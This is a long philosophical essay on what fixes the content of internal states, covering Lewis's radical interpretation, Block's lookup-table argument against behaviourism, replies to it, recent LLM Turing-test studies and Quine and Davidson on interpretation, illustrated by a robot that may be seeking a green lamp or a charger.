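# What fixes the content of a system's internal states: psychologism, behaviourism and functional-role accounts

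## What it means to fix the content of an internal state

People, animals and some machines seem to have internal states that are about things. When a pedestrian sees a cab coming and steps back from the kerb, the usual explanation is that something inside the pedestrian stands for the cab and guides the movement. The puzzle is how a state in the head can be about a cab in the street. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, traces the modern discussion of this puzzle to Franz Brentano, the Austrian psychologist who in 1874 made "direction toward an object" the mark of the mental. A theory of content is an account of which facts make a state about one thing rather than another. The candidates include the system's behaviour, its internal processing, the causes and effects of the particular state, and the system's ties to its surroundings.

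### Representation, content and attitude

In philosophy, a representation is an internal state that has content and can be wrong. Its content is what it is about or what it represents to be the case, for instance that the door is open. Martínez distinguishes the content from the vehicle, the item that carries it. In a brain, the vehicle might be one neuron or the activity of a whole population. Some contents are smaller than a complete thought. The concept *dog* has dogs as its content and is neither true nor false, whereas the belief that a dog is in the garden has a proposition as its content, which is true or false.

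Machine-learning researchers often use the word "representation" more loosely. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a usage on which any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of the data. On this usage, a hidden layer of a neural network represents the network's input regardless of what happens to the information afterwards. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as engineering vocabulary. But they object that it leaves open what fixes a representation's content, and that researchers still draw conclusions from it about what models represent.

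Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, each of which consists of an attitude and a content. One person can believe that it will rain, another can want it to rain, and a third can suppose that it will rain for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows why an interpreter needs both parts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, the system might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. If it represents an earthquake, it matters a great deal whether it believes that one has happened or has one as its goal.

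A goal is the content of a desire-like state. Philosophers disagree about whether that state must be something inside the system. Shea's *Representation and Agency* contrasts approaches on which having a goal means behaving in a certain pattern with approaches that require real internal representations. Chalmers avoids the related dispute over whether machines have minds at all by speaking of "generalized" attitudes. For example, a thermostat may have no beliefs, but it plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70.

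### A robot, a lamp and a charger

In an invented example, engineers train a robot to keep its battery full. In every training room, the charger stands under a green lamp. By the end of training, the robot has an inner state, G, which is active when the green lamp is in view and drives the robot towards it. The engineers then move the charger under a red lamp on the other side of the room and leave the green lamp where it was. The robot drives to the green lamp, where it can no longer charge.

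The robot has reached the lamp, which used to be a reliable sign of the charger but is now misleading. If the robot's goal is the lamp, it has achieved it, but if its goal is the charger, the sign has led it to the wrong place. Someone who had watched only the training would have had no reason to prefer either description of its goal.

### What a state is about, and what makes it so

The claim that G is about the lamp specifies G's content without explaining why G has it. Chalmers marks this difference with two terms from the study of language. Semantics assigns meanings, for example that a certain type of neuron represents edges. Metasemantics gives the conditions that make the assignment correct, for example that the neuron represents edges because of its causal connections with edges. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, makes the same distinction and holds that the two projects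 are largely independent. Two theorists can agree that G is about the lamp while one explains this by the robot's training history and the other by its present wiring.

Block also separates two things that a metasemantic theory might explain: what makes a state a belief rather than a desire, and what makes it the belief that snow melts rather than the belief that grass grows. Functionalists hold that a mental state's role among other states makes it the kind of state it is. They can accept a causal-role account of the attitude and still explain the content in another way. Both matters are unsettled for G, which might be a report (*green lamp ahead*), a command (*go to the green lamp*), or both at once, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan named a "pushmi-pullyu representation".

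### Facts that fix and facts that only indicate

Evidence can indicate what content a state has without giving the state that content, just as a thermometer reading can indicate a fever without making anyone feverish. What people say is good evidence of what they believe, but it is contested whether their readiness to say it is part of what gives the belief its content.

The philosopher David Lewis gives the standard statement of that question in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines interpreting a man called Karl from scratch, given P, the whole truth about Karl as a physical system: his movements, the light and sound he absorbs and emits, every particle in him, his physical history, and the causal and counterfactual dependences among all these. The task is to solve for the rest, which is Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed both in our language and in his, and the meanings of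 his sentences. Lewis is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not giving practical advice on getting to know someone. He uses the all-knowing interpreter, who calculates Karl's mind from his physics, only to dramatize that question. The solution depends mainly on the principles that connect P with the rest, such as the principle that Karl's attitudes should make sense of what he does.

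The same distinction separates underdetermination from indeterminacy. Content is underdetermined when the available evidence fits several contents, though one of them may be correct. It is indeterminate when no fact selects one. W. V. Quine claims that translation is indeterminate. As Nick Bostrom explains in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Quine means that there is nothing to discover about foreign meanings, which is a stronger claim than that they are hard to discover or that the evidence is always incomplete. The training record underdetermines the robot's goal. The goal is also indeterminate only if nothing else about the robot, known or unknown, could settle what it is.

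Lewis presupposes that two Karls who were physically exactly alike could not differ in belief, desire or meaning, so these are indeterminate wherever the physical facts, P, do not determine them. He grants that this sometimes happens. For example, several interpretations may fit a compulsive thief's confused desires, none of them well. But he denies that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about someone's beliefs, desires or truth conditions. A proof that they could, he writes, would show him only that some constraint was still missing. He calls this a credo and offers no argument that the missing constraint must exist.

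### Which facts may go in

Chalmers sorts programmes of interpretation by the facts an interpreter may use. *Behavioural* interpretation starts from behaviour alone. Chalmers places Donald Davidson, Quine and Daniel Dennett in this tradition, although Lewis describes Davidson's starting point as somewhat richer, since it includes the subject's beliefs as the subject would put them in his own words. *Physical* interpretation, Lewis's own kind, starts from all the physical facts about the subject. *Computational* interpretation, which AI research has made a practical project, starts from the algorithm a system is running and its computational states, together with relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

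The facts an interpreter starts from limit the answers it can give. If only behaviour counts, two robots that would move identically in every possible room must have the same goals, even if they work differently inside. An interpreter that uses physical or computational facts can tell them apart. Chalmers adds the environment because, on the most popular theories, content depends partly on a system's surroundings. If that is right, two copies of one network could have states about different things because their makers trained them in different rooms.

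In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) widened the input again to include facts about other members of the subject's kind, because he had come to think that he was wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. For example, a certain hardware state in one model of pocket calculator is the state of having a particular number in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of that model. The state keeps this interpretation even if a factory defect gives it an unusual role in one unit. Relying on the kind introduces a new source of indeterminacy, because it may be unclear which kind is relevant.

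In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block uses "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. On this doctrine, two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour while one was fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. Block argues for this with an imagined machine that converses by looking up stored replies. The label is unfortunate, because it already named a different view, that logic is a part of psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) describes the dispute over that view in German-speaking philosophy between 1890 and 1914. Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl attacked the view. One of Frege's charges was that it confuses being true with being taken to be true, and Block's thesis is consistent with that charge.

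Block's thesis also implies less about content than its name suggests. He defines intelligence as the possession of thought or reason, and he maintains that his machine has no mental states. If he is right, the same behaviour can occur with or without thought. Psychologism about content is the further claim that what a state is about depends on internal psychological structure and not on behaviour alone. To support that claim, a defender needs two systems that both have contentful states and would behave alike in every circumstance, but whose states are about different things. Block's machine cannot be one of them, because on his view it has no contentful states.

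### Information and use

Whatever facts they allow to fix content, most theories rely on one or both of two relations, which Chalmers calls information and use. Information concerns a state's causes. On an information principle, a state represents X when it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. Use concerns a state's effects. On a use principle, a state represents X roughly when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. On the classic use principle for desire, a system desires *p* roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about *p* if its beliefs were true. Researchers who study neural networks rely on both relations. They may find that a unit fires at pictures of cats, or amplify the unit and see whether the system starts to talk about cats.

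An internal state usually correlates with too many things for information alone to settle much about its content. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex whose firing correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a patch of texture. Landau and Keren discuss the general difficulty, which Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. Suppose that a horse in poor light sets off the state that dogs normally set off. The state then correlates with dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and if that disjunction is its content, the state is not mistaken when the horse sets it off. The problem is worse on a strict notion of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that *p* only when *p* is true. If representing always required carrying information in this sense, nothing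 could misrepresent.

One remedy is to consider what the state is useful for. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do, that a brain area responds to electric outlets that look like faces exactly as it does to faces. If information alone fixes its content, the area represents faces or outlets. If the relevant task is to identify other people, the response to an outlet is an error. This helps only if something settles what the task is. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat whose task is to solve the maze, but it may matter to a rat looking for food by any route, because rough walls can be climbed. The robot's engineers intended it to recharge, but whether their intention makes recharging the robot's own task is nearly the same question that the example began with.

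The output of the retina contains information about which object is in view, but in a format that needs a good deal of further processing. A state could also hold relevant information in an easily readable format without affecting behaviour, so usefulness is different from use. This is why the philosopher Harding's criterion, quoted in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires the system to use the information to perform its task. Chalmers thinks that use works better than information for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, but that it often leaves many indeterminacies. He notes that theorists increasingly combine the two.

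The combination does not obviously help with G. In the training rooms, G correlates equally well with the lamp and the charger, and it drives the robot to a spot where both stand. After the move, G still correlates with the lamp but no longer with the charger. This favours the lamp if correlations in the present environment count, but the new room makes no difference if only those in the learning environment count, as on some theories that appeal to function.

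### What an account must deliver

A theory of content has to assign a state a reasonably definite content. G correlates with a patch of green on the robot's camera sensor as well as with the lamp and the charger, and a theory that allowed any of these as G's content would not settle what the robot is seeking. Martínez lists as a widely agreed constraint that contents can be distal, meaning out in the world. For example, neuroscientists want to say that activity in a certain visual area represents the colour of the cab, rather than activity in an earlier visual area. A theory that only let states represent what happens at the sensor would violate this constraint.

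A theory of content must also leave room for error. For belief-like states, this means the content can be false. An unsatisfied desire is not false, and Martínez describes the corresponding fault in an imperative representation as being a command that should not be obeyed. Theorists disagree about what role the possibility of error should play. Harding counts it among the criteria for being a representation. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Chalmers treats it as a test that a theory must pass rather than as one of the facts that determine content. His view seems better, since we can know that a state can be wrong without knowing what it would be wrong about.

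Finally, the content should help to explain what the system does. For Shea, correct representation explains successful behaviour and misrepresentation explains failure. Calling behaviour successful does not imply approval, so even a stabbing can count as a success. The two descriptions of the robot explain different things. If G is about the lamp, its content explains why the robot crosses the room to a place with no power, whereas if G is about the charger, its content explains why such trips used to keep the battery full, and the latest trip counts as a failure. An obvious way to look for a difference between the two descriptions is to put the robot in more rooms and watch what it does.

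## Behavioural dispositions, and Block's argument that they are not enough

Behaviourism is the view that mental states are, or depend entirely on, dispositions to behave. These dispositions cover what the robot would do in every possible room, even rooms that nobody will ever build, so no record of what it has done could capture them all, however many rooms we put it in. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, explains that behaviourists prefer dispositions to actual behaviour because something can be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it.

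### Ryle's pure dispositions

Gilbert Ryle gave the view its best-known form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He thought that most people mistake what kind of thing a desire is when they think of it as something inside a person that makes the person act. Glass is brittle if it breaks easily, and on his account its brittleness is just that fact, not a hidden state that causes the breaking. Similarly, to say that someone is in pain is to say what he would do in certain circumstances, not to name a cause or an effect of anything. When we judge a performance intelligent, Ryle wrote, our inquiry is "not into causes" but into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents".

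Block calls these "pure" dispositions and writes them, to a first approximation, as a list of conditionals that may be infinitely long:

- If input *i*₁ occurs, the system produces output *o*₁.
- If input *i*₂ occurs, the system produces output *o*₂.
- And so on.

The robot's list of dispositions might say that it turns left if the green lamp is on its left. No line mentions the inner state G. A behaviourist can accept that G may be what gives this robot the listed dispositions, just as molecular bonds make glass brittle, but holds that having the goal consists in having those dispositions.

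The list must also avoid mental vocabulary, since otherwise it would explain one mental notion by another. This is hard because ordinary descriptions of behaviour are full of assumptions about the mind. In Block's example, a series of movements counts as throwing when it has one mental cause, but the same movements might be a dance to get rid of ants if they had a different cause.

### Three objections

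Block reviews three standard objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised the most influential of them in 1957. Suppose that wanting an ice cream cone is a disposition to take one when somebody offers it. A person who wants a cone will take it only if he knows that it is a cone, and will probably refuse it if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke. He will also refuse if he wants something else more, such as not having to return the favour. The analysis therefore needs clauses about what he believes and what else he wants. Those clauses use the mental terms that the analysis was meant to replace, and analysing them in turn brings in more mental terms.

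This objection is especially damaging for a theory of content. A disposition to drive to the green lamp is equally consistent with a desire for the lamp and with a desire for the charger combined with a belief that the charger is under the lamp. A change in what the robot wants can cancel out a change in what it believes, leaving the list of conditionals the same.

Hilary Putnam's objection develops the point that behaviour depends on groups of mental states, since different groups might then produce the same dispositions. Putnam imagined a community of "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, as a matter of law rather than chance. If they are possible, no behavioural disposition is necessary for pain. Nor would any be sufficient if people could pretend perfectly to be in pain while feeling none.

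The remaining objection is that people with complete paralysis, and hypothetical brains kept alive in vats, could be in pain without any of the usual dispositions. This challenges only the claim that the dispositions are necessary.

Block accepts that these objections refute behaviourist accounts of pain, and of belief and desire, which are the states that have content. But he thinks that behaviourism about intelligence can survive all three objections, and that refuting it requires a new argument.

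### From dispositions to capacities

The account of intelligence that Block has in mind begins with the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. If we define intelligence as passing this test, a machine that fails through bad luck is by definition not intelligent. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass avoids this problem, because a single result is then only evidence of the disposition.

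The choice of judge remains a problem, because an expert might recognise a truly intelligent machine as a machine from its style, while a naive judge might be fooled by a few tricks. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user types that her father is afraid of everybody, the word "father" triggers a stock question about her father. Block was a referee at a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum, where five of ten judges classified a version of this program as human.

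Block therefore removes the judge. For the sake of argument, he grants the behaviourist a definition of a "sensible" reply in non-mental terms. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including questions that a judge might have asked but did not.

The standard objections have less force against this definition. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, since pretending that well would seem to require intelligence. An overwhelming desire to seem intelligent would not give the system that ability. The objections still show that the disposition is not necessary for intelligence, because an intelligent machine might believe that it is better off seeming stupid, and an intelligent person might be paralysed.

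Block repairs this by replacing the disposition with a capacity. A capacity is specified by conditionals that mention internal conditions as well as inputs, of the form "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*". The internal conditions might include the right motivation, working muscles or an unbroken fuse. A paralysed person keeps the capacity to reply sensibly, although she cannot exercise it. An intelligent person who acts stupid also keeps it. As Chisholm and Geach pointed out, some beliefs and desires can stop someone from replying sensibly, but they do not take the capacity away.

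A strict behaviourist may think that any mention of internal states, even a purely physiological one, concedes too much. Block allows it because he intends to show that the improved definition, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence, fails too.

### The machine

To refute the definition, Block needs a system that has the capacity but is plainly not intelligent. He describes one that converses using a list.

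Two parties can type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour, because typing speed and the number of keys are both limited. Imagine that a large team of programmers goes through all these sequences and records on tape those in which at least one party's contributions make sense. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the recorded sequences that begin with A, chooses one at random and types out its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine then finds the sequences that begin with A, B and C in that order, chooses one and types out its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is over.

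A variant replaces the list of strings with a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening remark by the judge. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, write one reply to each, and so on down the tree. Each possible conversation is then a path from the top to the bottom. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has asked her to sit at a teletype and answer silly questions. In Block's later account she is Aunt Bubbles, and when asked to explain general relativity, she tells the judge to ask her nephew, the professor.

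Block's argument also applies to tests that last longer than an hour or don't involve typing. For a longer test, the programmers could make a longer list. To extend the argument beyond typing, Block imagines Martians whose eyes deliver pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Nobody would take this as a reason to deny that the Martians were intelligent. The programmers could in principle list everything a creature with such senses might encounter, and build a robot that acts as sensibly as a person in every situation.

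According to Block, the conversing machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. He concludes that "the capacity to emit sensible responses is not sufficient for intelligence", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. In the later account he adds that the machine is also a counterexample to the claim that there can be no mental difference without a behavioural one, a weaker doctrine than behaviourism that some of behaviourism's critics accept.

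The machine has its own capacity to reply, so it does not simply pass on its programmers' intelligence as a two-way radio passes on the replies of the person at the other end. The radio needs someone to hear each question and think of an answer, whereas the machine replies without its programmers ever hearing the judge. Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, because its information processing would be just as elementary.

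This does not imply that intelligent beings must process information as we do. Suppose we trade with Martians and enjoy their films, then discover that their psychology works differently from ours. Perhaps one species draws inferences directly from sentences in its ordinary language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes the logic easier. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. His thesis requires only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour, so many other kinds could still do so.

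### Is the machine too big to matter?

The most natural objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block himself gives the numbers behind it. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block assumes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of these are meaningful. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

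Other estimates differ greatly, but none makes the machine feasible. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to 500 characters at a time and mostly to common words, but still finds about 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. He puts the tree for fifty exchanges at about 10^17,500 nodes, although multiplying out his figures gives 10^18,350. The growth matters more than the exact total. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that such a table is finite for any bounded conversation, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the conversation's length.

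Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist is defining intelligence, and a definition must hold even in a universe with different physical laws. If intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity is as impossible as a married bachelor. He adds that the machine might be physically possible too, if matter in some region is infinitely divisible and a tape of any length could fit inside a head.

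This seems a good reply to someone who is defining intelligence, but it is much weaker against someone who uses conversation as evidence of intelligence. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, maintain that Turing never offered a definition and claimed only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in his game think. An impossibly large table is no counterexample to that claim. Block allows that performance is evidence of the underlying abilities. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) similarly denies that Block's argument makes behavioural tests useless for learning about internal processing, while granting that a robot with the right table could pass some of them. The table's size supports this position, because nothing in our universe could work that way. Sensible replies to a wide range of new questions are therefore a reason to think that some other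 process produces them.

### Time limits, definitions and exponential search

Another objection is that the machine can pass only tests of limited length, because its strings are finite. Block answers that people are limited as well, since they die. Few could get through a ninety-year test, and none a five-hundred-year one.

The objector may reply that only boredom, forgetfulness and death stop people, and that the human ability to converse is otherwise unlimited. Block agrees, but thinks that in saying this the objector concedes his case. Describing this unlimited ability requires distinguishing the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and imagining the language mechanisms supplied with endless memory and constant motivation to continue. A behaviourist cannot draw these distinctions, because they concern the mind's internal workings.

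Critics have also accused Block of redefining "intelligent". We normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, and he seems to add a requirement about what happens inside them. He responds with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones lets one of them move first, copies that move in his game against the other, and copies the reply back into the first game. We would stop admiring his chess as soon as we learned how he did it. So even on the ordinary concept of intelligence, performance can mislead us about whether someone has it.

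A more technical proposal draws on the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential growth of search. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly while avoiding such growth. This would exclude the machine, but it places a condition on internal processing, so Block counts anyone who adopts it as having accepted psychologism.

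Block also thinks the condition is ambiguous. If it means that a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may fail it, since our own methods may only delay the explosion long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, some variant of his machine might qualify. Either way, the condition could still admit other suspicious devices, such as a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the result to work out what you would type. This computer solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation need not cause an exponential explosion. Block believes it would not be doing philosophy when it reproduced your philosophical remarks, but he admits that he has not given a full argument for this.

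*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that likewise takes resources into account. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each has an intelligence density of log₂*m*/(*mb*), which falls as the table grows. A table covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^400 entries, so its density is practically zero. This is the answer Block would want, but it depends on how the system stores its replies, so on Block's reasoning the measure is another form of psychologism.

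### Does the machine's behaviour give it away?

The objections so far either dispute the machine's relevance or appeal to its internal processes to exclude it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour and not its internal processes. If so, the example supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein to support the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

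For this to work, something in the machine's behaviour must distinguish it from a thinking person. One candidate is its ignorance of anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block answers that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, and such a person would still be intelligent. The machine also has a fixed stopping point, but this would not show up within the hour. Behaviourists who appeal to what the machine would do after that face the question of unlimited tests again. Ben-Yami's approach is most plausible for the version that only types, since a real speaker does much besides answering. It is harder to apply to the robot version, which by hypothesis acts like a person in every situation it could meet in the time allowed.

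### Could the machine have a mind after all?

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, questions Ben-Yami and Block's shared view that the machine is unintelligent. He starts with an ordinary program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's psychology. The program keeps a store of her beliefs, including that her husband is called Herb. It reads a remark, works out a reply from the store, updates the store and waits for the next remark. McDermott assumes that such a model is possible and that it has mental states, though perhaps not conscious experience.

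He then transforms the program step by step. For each of the finitely many remarks that the judge could make first, an automatic procedure works out in advance what the program would reply and what its updated store would contain. It does the same for every possible second remark, every possible third, and so on until the hour runs out. The result is a gigantic list of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. Compilers routinely make small changes of the same kind to speed up programs. No step alters what the program would say, and McDermott sees no point in the series at which it would stop having a mind. He concludes that if the original program had beliefs, so does the table.

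He thinks people believe otherwise because they picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, and then attribute the clerk's ignorance to the whole machine. But the clerk corresponds to only one part of the machine. The tree diagram also doesn't specify how a device gets from one node to the next. A label for one of 10^17,500 nodes needs fewer than 60,000 bits, and in some devices those bits might encode what Aunt Bertha believes.

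These points do show that calling something a table reveals less about how it works than Block's readers may suppose. The transformation argument is weaker. Each step preserves the program's behaviour, but Block and the behaviourist disagree about whether that is enough to preserve its mind. The absence of a sharp boundary does not help much either, since small changes can reduce a heap of sand to a few grains even though no single grain's removal made the difference.

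McDermott himself observes that the store disappears along the way. At the start, one entry in it records Herb's name, and the program uses that entry whenever the name is relevant. By the end, "Herb" appears separately in an enormous number of branches. McDermott is content with this, and says that we are then in "behaviorist heaven", where any belief is equivalent to a vast but finite combination of dispositions. If a belief needs a vehicle, a single internal item that can affect many different replies, the table no longer believes that her husband is called Herb. Interpretationists, who ascribe whatever beliefs make best sense of behaviour, have less reason to care whether such an item exists.

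### What the argument leaves open

Even if Block is right about the machine, he has shown only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence. He says intelligent processing needs a certain "richness", perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more about what this is. He also doubts that all the unintelligent devices that could pass the test share any interesting kind of processing, since the table and the particle calculator work so differently.

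The argument is even less informative about content, since Block's machine has none. The Martians and we might both believe that it is raining, even though our brains store and use the belief in different ways. So some differences in processing don't change content, while the difference between a person's processing and the machine's removes it altogether. Neither case shows which differences would turn a belief about rain into a belief about snow. Block hints at one approach, close to functionalism, in a footnote where he says that certain devices lack intelligence because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours.

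### Language models and the Turing test

When Block wrote in 1981, no program could hold a convincing conversation for long. Language models now can, at least under some conditions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time. They told some of the models to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang. With this persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they chose the real person, and LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. They chose ELIZA in 23%, so they were not just guessing.

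The persona made a large difference. With only a short instruction to seem human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%, and GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only this way, scored 21%. More time did not help the interrogators much. In fifteen-minute games, they took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56%, both with the persona, and ELIZA 17%.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, a language with less training data and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. They set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose ChatGPT 5.2 and three were undecided. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate ability to tell the difference. Judges who relied on style, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

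Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. In 37 games without a time limit, only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, as in Turing's original description, and interrogators were right in only 16 of them. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models had passed elsewhere. Other models have since passed longer games, which makes this less likely. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and was prompted to use formal language, so the model and the prompt seem better explanations. Speech may also be harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

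None of these results shows that a system has the capacity Block defines, which covers every possible sequence of remarks. A test samples only a few conversations, and its outcome depends on what the judges expect people and machines to be like. Only 12% of Jones and Bergen's interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning, while many more made small talk. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test is best understood as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence.

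Even if a language model had the full capacity, it would not be Block's table. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion (4 × 10^11) adjustable numbers, whereas a table for conversations of just 100 words would need 10^400 entries. The network therefore has to use the same numbers to reply to a vast range of conversations, including many that nobody has had before. A network may well have memorised some passages word for word, but it could not have memorised a reply to every conversation. So Block's particular reason for calling his machine unintelligent, that someone thought of each reply in advance for that very conversation, does not apply to a language model.

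This does not imply that the network is intelligent. ELIZA fits into about two hundred lines of code and can respond to endless new sentences by reusing a few rules, and Block is surely right that it understands none of those sentences. A small, general system can therefore still have very simple processing. To find out whether a network's processing is richer, and whether it includes states with content, we have to know what the network does between receiving a remark and producing a reply.

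### What dispositions say about the robot

A dispositional account can at least assign the robot a goal, provided its list of conditionals is long enough. Suppose the robot would drive to a green lamp even in a room with no charger, and would ignore a charger in a room with no green lamp. Where it goes then depends on the lamp and not on the charger, so on this account its goal is the lamp. If it would instead give up on the lamp after a few useless trips and look elsewhere for power, the list would favour the charger. G and the robot's training matter only insofar as they affect what the robot would do.

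But this verdict assumes that the robot has no misleading beliefs. A robot that wants to charge its battery, and is unshakably convinced that power comes only from under green lamps, would make the same useless trips forever. Its list would match that of a robot that simply wanted the lamp. A dispositional theorist can either deny that the two robots differ or bring in beliefs. If beliefs are brought in, then, as Chisholm and Geach saw, the list no longer determines the goal by itself.

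The engineers might also build a copy that works from a table. The table would store a movement for every sequence of images its camera could record during the life of its battery. The copy would move exactly as the original does in every room. On the dispositional account, it would therefore have the same goal as the original, but Block would say that it did not want anything.

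## Content as the best interpretation of behaviour

Chisholm and Geach objected that behaviour reveals a desire only to someone who already knows what the agent believes. Interpretationists accept this and assign beliefs and desires together. On their view, a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best rational sense of what it does. The robot believes that the charger is under the green lamp if the best overall account of its movements includes that belief, whether or not any separate item inside the robot has that content.

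### The procedure

An interpreter first collects facts about what the system does and what it would do in situations that never arise. She then proposes a set of beliefs and desires, works out what a rational agent with that set would do, and checks the prediction against the behaviour. She also considers whether these are reasonable beliefs and desires for such a system to have. She scores many sets in this way and keeps the best. Like Lewis's interpreter of Karl, she is only a way of presenting a claim about which facts fix content, so the system can have a mind even if nobody carries out the procedure.

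Fit with behaviour alone cannot settle which interpretation is best. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ P(*s*)U(*a*, *s*). P(*s*) is the probability the agent assigns to a state of the world *s*, and U(*a*, *s*) is how much it values the result of doing *a* in that state. Very different pairs of P and U can lead to the same choices, just as the robot could behave the same way whether it wanted the lamp or the charger.

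In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis explains that an interpreter can attribute different beliefs to an agent and still predict the same behaviour, by changing the attributed desires to compensate. The computer scientist Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires will rationalise any behaviour. An interpreter therefore needs a standard for which beliefs and desires are reasonable, and the philosophers who developed the view chose different standards.

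### Quine and Davidson on interpreting a stranger

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist's only evidence is which sentences people would accept or reject under which sensory stimulation. Quine's main constraint is to avoid translations that make the speakers deny obvious truths, since a bad translation is more likely than such silliness. "Gavagai" might mean *rabbit*, but it might also mean *undetached part of a rabbit*, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts. If the linguist asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one, she has to translate "same" too, and she can adjust that translation to fit either hypothesis.

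Quine concludes that rival translation manuals could fit every disposition to speak and still disagree, so he calls translation indeterminate. He accepts the consequences for psychology and leaves belief and desire out of his strictest account of what exists, although he thinks talk of them is indispensable in daily life.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he holds them true. Kurt, for example, tends to hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. This depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes, so the interpreter cannot infer either from the observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity lets her work out the meaning by assuming that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true, by her own standards, and mostly consistent. Davidson thought interpretation required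 charity, because if an interpretation made nearly all of a creature's beliefs about rain false, we would have no reason to say that they were about rain. He later added preferences among sentences to the evidence, so that the interpreter could also use decision theory to work out the strengths of the speaker's beliefs and desires.

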